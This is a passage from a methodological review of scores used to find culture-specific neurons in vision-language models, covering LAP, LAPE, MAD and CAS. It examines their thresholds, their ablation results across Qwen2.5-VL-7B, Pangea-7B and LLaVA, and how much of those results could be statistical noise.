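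The study is harder to interpret because its first version describes a different third step. That step assigns each neuron in the pool only to the culture for which it fires most often, so no neuron can appear in two masks. Filling 25 separate masks of 1% would take 25% of all neurons. If only 5.2% pass the filter, the average mask can contain at most about 1,100 neurons, a fifth of the intended size. The first version also requires a firing probability above the 90th percentile for the assigned culture, which has no effect because every neuron in the pool has already exceeded the 95th.

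The two rules would generally produce very different masks, yet both versions of the study report the same LAPE results to the last digit. At most one description of how Zhao and colleagues obtained those results can be accurate. The code repository linked in the study should show which rule they used and how large the pool was. Until someone checks, LAPE's weak results for cultures are better evidence about this particular procedure than about entropy as a measure of cultural specificity.

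### Sensitivity to thresholds

Other studies also had to adjust LAPE's cut-offs. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used LAPE to look for neurons specific to 11 programming languages and English. They describe it as "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". With the default settings, the 95th percentile was 0.531 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B. The number of selected neurons varied by language, which made comparisons hard to interpret, so they selected the same number for each language, about 400.

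At that size, switching off a language's neurons mostly affected the model's predictions for that language. When the researchers switched off more neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the target language and the others generally widened, but it stayed small for C# and Java, which the model represents in much the same way as several other languages. In CodeLlama 7B, switching off more than 12,500 neurons (about 3.5% of the total) sometimes hurt predictions for other languages more than for the target. English was the only language for which they found neurons in CodeLlama whose removal clearly hurt the target most.

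Kargaran and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama's code-heavy training led it to share neurons between programming languages. If so, no threshold would fix the problem, because the model has no neurons specific to one language. Vision-language models could likewise share neurons between neighboring cultures.

Selecting more neurons can also help. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions in one language while they switched off that language's LAPE neurons and boosted those of another. The model answered in the second language 42% of the time when they selected 1% of neurons, and 55% of the time when they selected 5%. The right cut-off seems to depend on the model, the categories and the intended use of the neurons.

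In vision-language models, a minimum firing probability can exclude many neurons besides those specific to a single festival. With 1,200 image tokens and 80 text tokens, a neuron that fired on every text token but never on the image would have a firing probability of about 6%. If the 95th-percentile threshold is near 0.5, as it is in these text models, that neuron would be excluded no matter how strongly it preferred one culture.

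### Features instead of neurons

Some researchers think the problem lies with neurons themselves, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a very large collection. These features can be studied instead of neurons, and ideally each one stands for one recognizable concept.

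*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) adapts LAPE to sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.2 1B. The autoencoders have 131,072 features in each of 16 layers, but only the 32 strongest can be active in a layer at any token. The average feature is therefore active on at most 0.02% of tokens, and the 95th percentile of firing probabilities falls to 0.0007. Setting the threshold at this percentile requires neurons to be active on half of all tokens, but it removes almost no autoencoder features.

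The researchers replaced it with stricter rules. A feature must be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples for at least one language. It then counts as specific to every language for which its firing probability is at least half of its maximum across languages, and only features with a single such language qualify. In practice, this tests how far the top language is ahead of the second. None of the toy neurons would pass. N2 fires too rarely, while N4 counts as specific to two cultures and N5 to three. N3 fails because its firing probability for B, C and D is 0.30, exactly half of its 0.60 for A. If it fired on 29% of tokens for those three, it would be the only neuron specific to A.

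These rules selected 540 of about two million features. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages. The effects were more confined to that language than those of suppressing neurons selected with ordinary LAPE. The features were also much better than the neurons at identifying a text's language in Llama 3.2 1B, but the two performed about equally well in the Gemma 2 models.

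Some of the features seem to have cultural content. Andrylie and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from the passages that activated it most strongly. Two Korean features appeared to represent King Sejong and the invention of the Hangul alphabet, and a Hindi feature appeared to represent the word "Pakistan". But each selected feature is active in at least 98% of the examples in its language, and surely not all of the Hindi texts mention Pakistan, so the strongest passages show only part of what such a feature responds to. One feature selected as specific to Japanese also responded strongly to parts of Bulgarian words.

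Switching from neurons to features would not by itself make rare cultural knowledge easier to find. A feature active only on the name Makar Sankrant would fire on far fewer than the 10% of tokens these rules require.

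## Scores based on difference and margin: MAD and CAS

LAP uses only the target culture's firing probability, and LAPE treats all cultures alike. MAD and CAS compare a neuron's response to the target culture with its response to the others. MAD measures how far the neuron's response to the target culture is from its average response, and CAS measures the gap between its responses to its top two cultures.

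### MAD: distance from the average

MAD stands for mean activation difference, and there are two formulas for it. In the first version of their study, Zhao and colleagues use M(c), the sum of a neuron's positive gate values over a culture's tokens divided by T(c), the number of those tokens. The score is

MAD(c) = M(c) − (average of M over the other cultures)

The published version uses firing probability and takes the absolute value:

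MAD(c) = |P(c) − (average of P over all cultures)|

Including the target culture in the average doesn't change the ranking, because with 25 cultures it multiplies every difference by 24/25. The other two changes matter more.

The published formula does not measure activation strength. A neuron that fires equally often for every culture but more strongly for culture A therefore scores 0 for A under this formula, though its score is positive under the first one.

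The other change is the absolute value. The toy neurons from the comparison of LAP and LAPE show its effect, assuming that each has an average gate value of 1 when it fires, so that M equals P:

| Neuron | Behavior | P for A, B, C, D | Signed MAD for A | Absolute MAD for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | almost always on | 0.92, 0.90, 0.91, 0.91 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| N2 | rare but selective | 0.08, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.070 | 0.053 |
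| N3 | clearly prefers A | 0.60, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.225 |
| N4 | active for two related cultures | 0.60, 0.58, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| N5 | quiet for A | 0.10, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | −0.400 | 0.300 |

The signed form ranks N3 first and N5 last. The absolute form ranks N5 first, so a one-neuron mask for A would contain the neuron that fires least for A relative to the other cultures. N5 fires on 10% of A's tokens and half of the other cultures' tokens, so switching it off should reduce performance on the other cultures more than on A. N5's inactivity could still give the model information about A, but setting its gate to zero can't test this because the gate is already mostly closed on A's tokens.

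N4 causes a similar problem for the other three cultures. Its absolute score is 0.185 for B and 0.195 for C and D, higher than any other neuron's. If each mask held one neuron, B's mask would contain N4 because it fires often for B, and the masks for C and D would contain it because it doesn't fire often for them.

Quiet neurons like N5 probably make up less than half of a real mask. A neuron that fires on 4% of tokens on average can fall at most 4 percentage points below that average, but it can rise far above it. Most gate values in comparable language models are negative, so large deviations should more often be upward. Neurons that fire on around half of all tokens can deviate equally far in either direction, so the absolute form could select many quiet neurons among them.

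It is unclear which formula produced the study's results. The first and published versions report identical MAD results, although two different formulas would almost certainly have selected different neurons. Later work with the same first author suggests that the study used the absolute form. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) uses this form to find neurons for emotions in speech. In their study of emotional speech generation, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues write that "this implementation" favors neurons that differ strongly from their average "in either direction". If they reused the code from the culture study, the first version described MAD incorrectly.

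In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pangea-7B, MAD's masks do about twice as much damage to performance on other cultures as CAS's masks. Neurons like N5 would have that effect, but so would neurons like N4, which both forms of MAD rank highly, so we can't tell from the culture results which kind is responsible.

### CAS: the lead over the runner-up

CAS stands for contrastive activation selection. The published version renames it ConAct, for contrastive activation margin, and keeps the formula. For each neuron, Zhao and colleagues find the culture with the highest firing probability and subtract the second-highest:

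CAS(c) = P(top culture) − P(runner-up), if *c* is the top culture

CAS(c) = −∞ otherwise

For A, the CAS is 0.30 for N3, 0.07 for N2, 0.02 for N4 and 0.01 for N1. N5 can't enter A's mask because A isn't its top culture. Signed MAD is the only other score that ranks N3 first. It ranks N4 near the top, but CAS ranks N4 near the bottom because the neuron's value for B is almost as high as its value for A.

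N2 comes second because CAS has no minimum firing probability, whereas LAPE's 95th-percentile filter removes neurons that rarely fire. A neuron that fires on few tokens can therefore qualify under CAS if its lead is large enough in percentage points. A neuron that fires only on the name of one festival is still excluded. If it fires on 0.02% of India's tokens and never elsewhere, its score is 0.0002, a fiftieth of the score of N1, which is almost always on.

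Because of the −∞, a neuron can belong to only one culture's mask, but it can still fire for other cultures. N3 belongs to A's mask but fires on 30% of the tokens from B, C and D, so switching it off removes its activation on those tokens too.

Exclusivity also means that a culture can lead on too few neurons to fill its mask. In the toy example, no neuron has C or D clearly on top. The real study has 25 cultures and 530,432 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the average culture leads on about 21,200 neurons, four times as many as its mask needs. A pooled group may lead on far fewer, because pooling averages out the extremes of its members. The descriptions don't explain what happens when a culture leads on too few. In the emotion study, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman assign zero instead of −∞ to all but the top category, but that wouldn't help because the remaining places in the mask would go to neurons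 with tied scores.

### What a similar culture does to the score

Because CAS depends on the runner-up, a single similar culture can change a neuron's score drastically. Suppose researchers add a culture E that closely resembles A: N1 fires on 91% of its tokens, N2 on 7%, N3 on 55%, N4 on 59% and N5 on 12%. Alternatively, they keep the original four cultures but merge A and B into one group with equal numbers of tokens from each. The scores for A, or for the merged group, become:

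| Neuron | Original four cultures | E added | A and B merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| N2 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| N4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| N1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| N5 | not eligible | not eligible | not eligible |

Adding E cuts N3's score to a sixth of its previous value, although N3 responds to A as before. Its absolute MAD score falls much less, from 0.225 to 0.19, because one extra culture shifts an average only slightly. Merging A and B makes N4, previously a poor candidate, the best one.

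CVQA separates some related cultures and pools others. The Chinese-language questions from China and Singapore stay separate, so a neuron that responds to something common in both sets of photographs gets a low score for either. The seven Spanish-speaking countries form one group, so a neuron that responds to something they share can get a high score. Pooling also lowers the scores of neurons specific to a smaller group within the pool. Marathi questions make up 101 of the 661 Indian questions used for identification. A neuron that fires on 60% of the tokens in these questions and 30% everywhere else would have a lead of 0.30 if Marathi were a separate culture. In the pooled Indian group, its lead would be under 0.05, assuming that all questions contribute equally many tokens.

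Dropping neurons like N4 makes sense when looking for neurons that distinguish two cultures, but it can miss most of what a model uses for either one. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* shows this for languages. Of the neurons it associates with Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B, 93% are shared with at least one other language, and 58% belong to the pair of Chinese and Japanese. The researchers replaced the gate values of 232 neurons shared by exactly these two languages with the average from the other languages. The geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell to about 29% of its previous level for Chinese and 40% for Japanese. Doing the same to the neurons assigned to Chinese alone had almost no effect on Chinese.

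The two languages share many characters, which probably explains much of this. Other pairs share far fewer neurons, with only 129 for French and Spanish and 26 for Indonesian and Vietnamese, and the researchers found that these languages have enough neurons of their own for single-language sets to do substantial damage. A margin score would therefore work well for French and badly for Chinese in the same model. It is an open question which cultures are in the same position as Chinese, but if Malaysia's food and architecture activate mostly the same neurons as Indonesia's, CAS will assign few strong neurons to either and leave out the shared ones.

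### Does variance across cultures justify CAS?

Zhao and colleagues give a different reason for preferring CAS to MAD. They calculated each neuron's average firing probability over the 25 cultures and its standard deviation across them, and found that many neurons have a standard deviation larger than their average:

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pangea-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with standard deviation above average | 65,101 (12.27%) | 50,772 (9.57%) | 148 (0.03%) |
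| Mean standard deviation | 0.0153 | 0.0174 | 0.0201 |
| Largest standard deviation | 0.171 | 0.197 | 0.160 |

They argue that a large deviation from the average may reflect "high intrinsic variability" rather than cultural specialization, and that CAS is less sensitive to this variability. They therefore expected CAS to do better than MAD in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pangea-7B, and expected the two scores to select similar neurons in LLaVA.

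The argument has a problem, because neurons whose standard deviation exceeds their average are mostly neurons that fire rarely. The largest standard deviation in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is 0.171, so all 65,101 of these neurons must fire on less than 17.1% of tokens on average. Given the reported mean and spread of the standard deviations, Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, implies that at most 2.3% of all neurons have a standard deviation above 0.10. At least four fifths of the 65,101 neurons therefore fire on less than 10% of tokens on average.

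MAD probably selects few of these neurons. Across all neurons and cultures in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the typical (root-mean-square) deviation from a neuron's average is about 2.0 percentage points. If deviations followed a normal distribution, the largest 1% would exceed 5 points. A neuron that fires on 2% of tokens on average would have to fire on at least 7% of the target culture's tokens to enter the mask. Some neurons will do so, but those that fire more often have more room for large differences.

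When a rare neuron does get selected, its high variance may be desirable, because all these scores are meant to find variation between cultures. In the toy example, N2 is the only neuron with a standard deviation (0.030) above its average (0.028), and it fires eight times as often for A as for any other culture. A neuron that fires for one of 25 cultures and never for the rest has a standard deviation 4.9 times its average, whatever its firing probability. Variation between photographs from the same culture could make the scores misleading, but the study doesn't measure it.

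CAS doesn't penalize high variance as such, either. A neuron that fires on 10% of tokens for one culture and never for the other 24 scores 0.096 with MAD and 0.10 with CAS. If it fires on 10% of tokens for three cultures and never for the other 22, it scores 0.088 with MAD for each of the three, but 0 with CAS. Both neurons have a standard deviation well above their average. CAS separates them only because three cultures tie for the second neuron's highest activation rate, so the better argument for CAS is that it avoids neurons shared between cultures.

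LLaVA is also an odd choice for the low-variance case, because its mean standard deviation is the highest of the three models. Only 148 of its neurons have a standard deviation above their own mean, because very few of its neurons fire rarely in every culture. MAD and CAS both measure differences in percentage points, and measured that way, LLaVA's neurons vary the most on average.

The predictions were half right. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pangea-7B, switching off the neurons CAS selects does more culture-specific damage than switching off those MAD selects, but the two models have closely related decoders, so the two results aren't independent confirmations. In LLaVA, the two scores perform about equally, with MAD slightly ahead, but they seem to select different neurons. MAD's neurons are mostly in layers 15 to 24, while CAS selects relatively more from layers 0 to 6.

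In other work, how much CAS improves on MAD depends on the task. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman switched off 0.5% of the decoder's neurons in three audio models and tested how well the models recognized emotions. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the change in accuracy was 13.3 points worse for the target emotion than for the others when MAD chose the neurons, and 15.3 points worse when CAS did. The figures for MAD and CAS were 12.4 and 12.1 in Kimi-Audio, and 13.2 and 15.3 in Audio Flamingo 3. The differences between the two scores are small compared with the effects themselves. The scores should agree more when there are few categories. With only two, CAS is twice the absolute MAD score of the top category. The emotion datasets have a handful of categories, so a close runner-up is less likely than among 25 cultures.

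CAS had a larger advantage over MAD when Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues amplified neurons to change the emotion of generated speech. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, doubling the gate values of the neurons selected by MAD raised the share of outputs with the requested emotion by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for CAS, according to one automatic judge. Neurons that are quiet for the target emotion could explain part of this gap. The absolute form of MAD can select them, and there is little reason to expect amplifying them to help.

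### The 1% is a budget

None of the four scores determines how many neurons are specific to a culture. Zhao and colleagues rank all neurons and take the top 1% for each culture, so that every score gets a mask of the same size. They describe the cut-off as a hyperparameter, a setting that researchers choose. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this selects about 5,304 neurons for every culture, even if the model has no neurons specialized for that culture.

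With CAS, the 25 masks can't overlap, so if all of them are full, they contain about 132,600 neurons, a quarter of the decoder. A neuron's lead therefore only has to be roughly among the largest quarter of all leads, which is much less demanding than "top 1%" suggests. Chance alone also gives every neuron some lead.

The best mask size depends on what the masks are for. In the emotion-recognition study, even small masks impaired recognition of the target emotion more than the others. Larger masks did more damage overall but spread it more widely across emotions, and Zhao, Schuller and Sisman chose 0.5% as a compromise. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues tried 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 1% with CAS and found weak effects at 0.1%. At 1%, amplifying the neurons for happiness also made requests for sad speech succeed 4.4 percentage points more often.

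Selecting the same number of neurons for every culture makes the scores easier to compare, but it hides how that number would vary between cultures, which would be interesting in itself. With a single minimum lead for the whole model, some cultures would probably get many neurons and others hardly any. The language study that found the shared Chinese and Japanese neurons uses one threshold for all neurons, so it could show that Chinese has few neurons of its own. The threshold still has to be chosen, and as the researchers loosened it, the selected neurons' effects became steadily less confined to their target languages.

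### No test against "no cultural difference"

Researchers could also test whether a neuron's preference is real before they label it. None of the four scores includes such a test, although other studies of neurons do. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) looks for neurons that respond to grammatical categories and filters its candidates with a chi-squared test, which compares how often a neuron is active for each category with the frequency expected if category made no difference.

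*Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) compares how neurons respond to original literary prose and to AI-written text. It runs a t-test on each of 98,304 neurons and requires a p-value below about 10⁻⁸ to correct for the number of tests. It then ranks neurons by effect size, the difference between the two averages divided by the spread within each kind of text. Dividing by the spread would address the worry about intrinsic variability when comparing cultures, because a neuron whose firing varies widely from photograph to photograph would need a larger difference to rank highly. The study still selects a fixed number of neurons, the top 500, so a significance test doesn't remove the need for a budget.

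A stricter test can eliminate even the highest-scoring candidates. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) searched TabPFN, a model for tabular data, for neurons that respond to a single type of medical diagnosis. For each diagnosis, they ranked the neurons by how much their activity reveals about whether a patient has it. A neuron has a high "surprisal" for a diagnosis if few other neurons reveal as much about it. The neuron's selectivity for that diagnosis is its surprisal for it divided by the sum of its surprisals for all diagnoses. If no neuron prefers any diagnosis, the p-value is (1 − selectivity)^(*C* − 1), where *C* is the number of diagnoses. They then multiplied the p-value by twice the number of neuron–diagnosis pairs, because they had searched all of them.

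They did this for four prediction tasks and reported the best pair for each. Two of those pairs passed the test, with selectivities of 0.73 and 0.62. The other two had selectivities of 0.53 and 0.30 and corrected p-values of 0.89 and 1.00. With 530,432 neurons and 25 cultures, the same formula would require a selectivity of about 0.57, so more than half of a neuron's total surprisal would have to come from one culture. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that the test assumes the categories are independent, which China and Singapore are not, and that it does not account for the uncertainty that comes from having little data.

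When comparing cultures, the choice of what to count as one observation matters more than the choice of test. Suppose a neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B fires on 92% of the tokens in the 39 correctly answered Japan questions and 91% of those in the 450 correctly answered India questions, with 1,280 tokens per question. A test that treated every token as an independent observation would put this one-point difference at about 7.5 standard errors, which would be overwhelming evidence that the neuron fires more often for Japan. But the Japan tokens come from at most 39 photographs, and ordinary variation between photographs could shift the Japan average by more than one point.

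## From selective to needed: what switching neurons off shows

All four scores rank neurons by how they fire, so a high rank is at most evidence that a neuron is selective. To test whether the selected neurons are needed, Zhao and colleagues switch them off and have the model answer the evaluation half of the questions, which they did not use to rank the neurons.

Each mask sets the gates of 1% of the decoder's neurons to zero while the model answers the English questions. The model always generates the most probable next token, up to 20 tokens. Nothing in this procedure is random, so the mask causes every changed answer.

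Zhao and colleagues test each mask on the questions of all 25 cultures, which gives a 25 by 25 grid for every score and model. The 25 diagonal cells pair each mask with its own culture, and their average is the self-effect. The average of the other 600 cells is the cross-effect. The main measure of cultural specificity is the self–cross gap, which is the self-effect minus the cross-effect.

The subtraction corrects for some masks doing more damage than others whatever the questions are about, and for some cultures' questions being more affected than others whatever the mask. Each mask and each culture appears once on the diagonal and 24 times off it, so both kinds of difference cancel out of the average gap, though not out of the gap for a single culture.

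The effect of switching neurons off is measured by the change in accuracy and the flip rate, which is the share of answers that change. Switching off the neurons that CAS selected for Romania changed 27 of Pangea-7B's 151 answers to the Romanian questions, a flip rate of 17.9%. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points, a net loss of 17 right answers. Between 17 and 22 right answers became wrong, and up to 5 wrong answers became right. Any other changes were from one wrong answer to another, which count as flips but don't affect accuracy.

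### The main results

Accuracy changes are in percentage points, and flip rates are percentages of all questions:

| Model and score | Accuracy: self | Accuracy: cross | Accuracy: gap | Flips: self | Flips: cross | Flips: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B** | | | | | | |
| Random | −0.19 | – | – | 4.66 | – | – |
| LAP | +0.96 | +1.07 | −0.08 | 17.05 | 17.21 | −0.16 |
| LAPE | +0.56 | +0.61 | −0.05 | 4.64 | 4.12 | +0.52 |
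| MAD | −4.64 | −1.31 | −3.33 | 12.03 | 5.96 | +6.07 |
| CAS | −5.52 | −0.64 | −4.88 | 12.61 | 4.25 | +8.36 |
| **Pangea-7B** | | | | | | |
| Random | 1.02 (no sign given) | – | – | 6.45 | – | – |
| LAP | +1.00 | +0.89 | +0.11 | 24.10 | 23.82 | +0.28 |
| LAPE | −0.74 | −0.37 | −0.38 | 6.52 | 6.18 | +0.34 |
| MAD | −4.20 | −1.34 | −2.86 | 13.55 | 8.80 | +4.75 |
| CAS | −4.33 | −0.72 | −3.61 | 12.99 | 7.34 | +5.65 |
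| **LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B** | | | | | | |
| Random | −0.50 | – | – | 7.01 | – | – |
| LAP | −2.50 | −2.74 | +0.24 | 17.82 | 17.74 | +0.08 |
| LAPE | −4.43 | −4.44 | +0.01 | 11.44 | 11.28 | +0.15 |
| MAD | −1.46 | −0.53 | −0.93 | 7.74 | 6.56 | +1.18 |
| CAS | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.76 | 9.58 | 7.63 | +1.95 |

LAP's masks change about one answer in six in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and one in four in Pangea-7B, but they do so equally for every culture, as one would expect if the masks consist mostly of neurons that are active nearly all the time. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman found an extreme case in their study of emotion recognition, where LAP's masks lowered Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy by 34.6 points on the target emotion and 35.3 points on the others.

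Masking the neurons LAPE selects in Qwen2.5-VL-7B changes 4.64% of answers, about the same as masking random neurons (4.66%). *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* reports a similar result for the text model Gemma-3-12B, where removing the neurons selected by LAPE, or by a variant designed to isolate culture, had a negligible effect on test scores. In LLaVA, LAPE's masks do more damage than any others, but they affect all cultures alike.

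Only MAD and CAS produce clear self–cross gaps. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking the neurons that CAS selects for a culture changes 12.6% of the answers about that culture and 4.25% of the answers about other cultures. The second figure is slightly lower than with a random mask. The gaps are smaller in Pangea-7B and much smaller in LLaVA. Zhao and colleagues suggest that LLaVA stores cultural information more diffusely.

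### Which answers change

Dividing the accuracy change by the flip rate gives the net change in correct answers per changed answer. As a benchmark, suppose that a mask changed answers regardless of how sure the model was, and that each changed answer became one of the other three options at random. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the evaluation half averages 57% across the 25 cultures. Of 100 changed answers, 57 would go from right to wrong, while about 14 of the 43 wrong ones would become right, for a net loss of 43 correct answers. The same calculation gives a net loss of 32 for Pangea-7B and 29 for LLaVA.

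These are the actual net losses per 100 changed answers:

| Mask | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pangea-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: indiscriminate changes | 43 | 32 | 29 |
| CAS, own culture | 44 | 33 | 15 |
| MAD, own culture | 39 | 31 | 19 |
| CAS, other cultures | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| MAD, other cultures | 22 | 15 | 8 |
| LAP, own culture | gain of 6 | gain of 4 | 14 |

With a random mask, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives only 4 fewer right answers for every 100 answers that change. This is probably because a small disturbance changes an answer only when two options are nearly tied, and the change is then almost as likely to help as to hurt. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pangea-7B, the masks for a question's own culture change more answers than random masks do, and many of the original answers must have been well supported by what the model had learned. Losing such answers is better evidence of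 lost knowledge than the flip rate alone.

Lost knowledge would be easier to distinguish from resolved ties if studies reported the direction of each change. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which examines how vision-language models handle conflicts between an image and what they already know, counts a flip only when the model switches from the expected answer to the competing one. Zhao and colleagues count every change, so their flip rate includes both.

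### How much could be noise

The smallest culture groups have 100 to 102 evaluation questions, so one answer is worth about one point of accuracy. For each question, the change in correctness is −1, 0 or +1. The variance of this change is at most the flip rate minus the square of the average change. For CAS in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that is

0.126 − 0.055² ≈ 0.123

The standard deviation is therefore at most 0.35. With 101 questions, the standard error of a culture's accuracy change is at most

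0.35 / √101 ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

The average over 25 cultures is much more precise. Weighting each culture equally and using the actual question counts gives a standard error of about 0.6 points, though 0.7 is safer because many questions share a photograph and their answers may change together. The average self-effect of −5.52 is then about eight standard errors from zero, so the effect is almost certainly real. Pangea-7B's average of −4.33 is nearly as certain.

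Most results for single cultures are less than two standard errors from zero. For a group of about 100 questions, a change must be roughly 7 points to reach that threshold.

Large individual drops also need caution because the grid contains so many results. In Pangea-7B, the biggest drops that Zhao and colleagues mention are 11.3 points for Romania and 8.6 for Ireland with CAS, and 9.4 for Singapore and 7.8 for Egypt with MAD. If every CAS mask in this model had the same true effect of −4.3 points, the largest of 25 measured drops would typically be around 10 points, given standard errors of about 3 points. Romania's result is therefore weak evidence that the model has more specialized neurons for Romania than for other cultures.

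In LLaVA, the standard error of each average is about 0.5 points. The accuracy gaps of −0.93 for MAD and −0.76 for CAS are too close to tell the two scores apart, and neither is clearly different from zero. However, CAS's flip-rate gap of 1.95 points is more than three standard errors from zero, so LLaVA probably has neurons that matter slightly more for one culture than for others.

The advantage of CAS over MAD is also less certain than the average effects. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their accuracy gaps differ by 1.55 points, or about two standard errors if the two results are independent. In Pangea-7B, they differ by 0.75 points, less than one standard error. These standard errors account only for the choice of evaluation questions, not for the choice of identification half, which would also change the masks.

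### How good are the controls?

Random masks draw neurons from all layers, but CAS selects more neurons in some layers than in others. Its masks could do more damage simply because they concentrate on sensitive layers. To check this, Zhao and colleagues also tried a random mask with the same number of neurons in each layer as CAS. It affected accuracy and flips about as much as the ordinary random mask did. They give no figures, but this makes it unlikely that the choice of layers explains the results.

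They report one random result per model and no spread across different random draws. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman later averaged five random masks, and *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* averaged ten. The second study shows why this matters. It tested neurons that support cultural knowledge in general, using multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | All neurons on | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off (standard deviation) |
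|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, BLEnD | 64.2% | 37.9% | 63.6% (0.5) |
| Gemma-3-12B, CulturalBench | 78.1% | 62.0% | 77.3% (0.3) |
| Gemma-3-27B, BLEnD | 61.4% | 40.0% | 62.2% (3.2) |
| Gemma-3-27B, CulturalBench | 81.3% | 69.8% | 78.3% (7.1) |

In the smaller model, it hardly matters which random neurons are switched off. In the larger one, it matters so much that a drop of more than 11 points on CulturalBench was not statistically significant. Comparing that drop with only one random mask could have made it look either decisive or unremarkable. The researchers required the selected neurons to do more damage than both the average random mask and a single mask drawn from the ten random ones.

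In the culture study, the masks for the other 24 cultures are a better control than a random mask, because they are the same size as the tested mask and come from the same procedure. The comparison between 12.6% and 4.25% of answers changed in Qwen2.5-VL-7B doesn't depend on a random mask.

This control is imperfect because CAS selects neurons that fire more often for one culture, so setting them to zero changes more activations on that culture's questions whatever the neurons do. If the neurons in a mask fired on 30% of tokens for their own culture and 20% for others, switching them off would close 1.5 times as many gates on their own culture's questions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B the flip rate is three times as high, but flips may not grow in proportion to the number of closed gates. A stricter control would use neurons that fire just as selectively on something unrelated to the culture, such as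 the size of the photographs.

The results for emotions look stronger, with self–cross gaps of 12 to 15 points for MAD and CAS, but they have an additional weakness because all recordings of angry speech have the same right answer, "anger". A mask that only made the model less likely to answer "anger" would lower accuracy on those recordings and slightly raise it on the rest. CAS's masks do raise accuracy on the other emotions in all three audio models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. This explanation doesn't apply to CVQA, where the right answer to a question about India is usually a dish, a festival or a building, and hardly ever "India".

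Switching neurons off also tests only whether a behavior needs them. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* distinguishes this from patching, which tests whether restoring a component's activation restores the behavior. The culture study only switches neurons off. In the emotion study, amplifying the neurons selected by CAS raised accuracy on the target emotion by 1.9 to 3.4 points, but there too a bias toward one answer could produce the gain. A more demanding test would be to amplify the India neurons and check whether the model answers more Indian questions correctly.

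### Why CAS affects other cultures less

CAS assigns each neuron to at most one culture, so switching off the neurons in the Norway mask leaves every neuron in the India mask on. MAD can put a neuron that responds to something common in both Malaysia and Indonesia in both countries' masks. Switching off either mask then also removes part of what the model needs for the other culture.

For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose that the damage from a mask is spread evenly over its neurons, and that two MAD masks share 15% of their neurons on average. Switching off one culture's mask would then lower the other culture's score by 15% of that other culture's self-effect, or about 0.7 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.6 in Pangea-7B. These drops match the difference between MAD's and CAS's cross-effects in both models, so a 15% overlap would explain the whole difference even if the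 neurons CAS finds are individually no more specific than MAD's.

Zhao and colleagues don't report how much the masks overlap. One could count the shared neurons, or assign each neuron only to the culture for which its MAD score is highest and repeat the test. If MAD's cross-effect then fell to the level of CAS, the advantage of CAS would come from its rule against overlap rather than from the comparison with the runner-up.

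A small average cross-effect can also hide damage to a closely related culture. If the Malaysia mask lowered accuracy on Indonesian questions by 5 points and did nothing to the other 23 cultures, its average cross-effect would be only −0.2 points. Zhao and colleagues see larger effects between related cultures with MAD in Pangea-7B, especially among the African and Asian groups. With CAS in the same model, they report that most effects on other cultures are within 1.5 points of zero.

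### When removing neurons helps

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LAP's masks raise accuracy by about one point on average, both for the culture they target and for others. Zhao and colleagues compare this to pruning, where removing overly dominant or noisy neurons can improve a network's performance.

This is possible, but the gain may not exist. LAP's masks change so many answers that the standard error of their self-effect is about 0.7 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.8 in Pangea-7B, so the gains of 0.96 and 1.00 points could easily be due to chance. The equally positive cross-effects add little evidence, because the masks share most of their neurons and are tested on the same questions, so they will produce nearly the same result. In LLaVA, LAP's masks reduce accuracy by 2.5 points, so removing the neurons that fire most doesn't generally improve accuracy.

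Zhao and colleagues also notice that switching off any culture's neurons tends to improve Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers for some cultures, such as Bulgaria and Amharic-speaking Ethiopia, and to worsen them for others, such as Brazil and China. They suggest that the switched-off neurons were interfering with the answers for Bulgaria and Ethiopia.

The accuracies without a mask point to a simpler explanation:

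| Culture group | Accuracy, identification half | Accuracy, evaluation half | Tendency under masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 60.0% | 50.0% | improves |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 54.7% | 42.7% | improves |
| Brazil | 69.7% | 69.0% | gets worse |
| China | 71.6% | 73.1% | gets worse |

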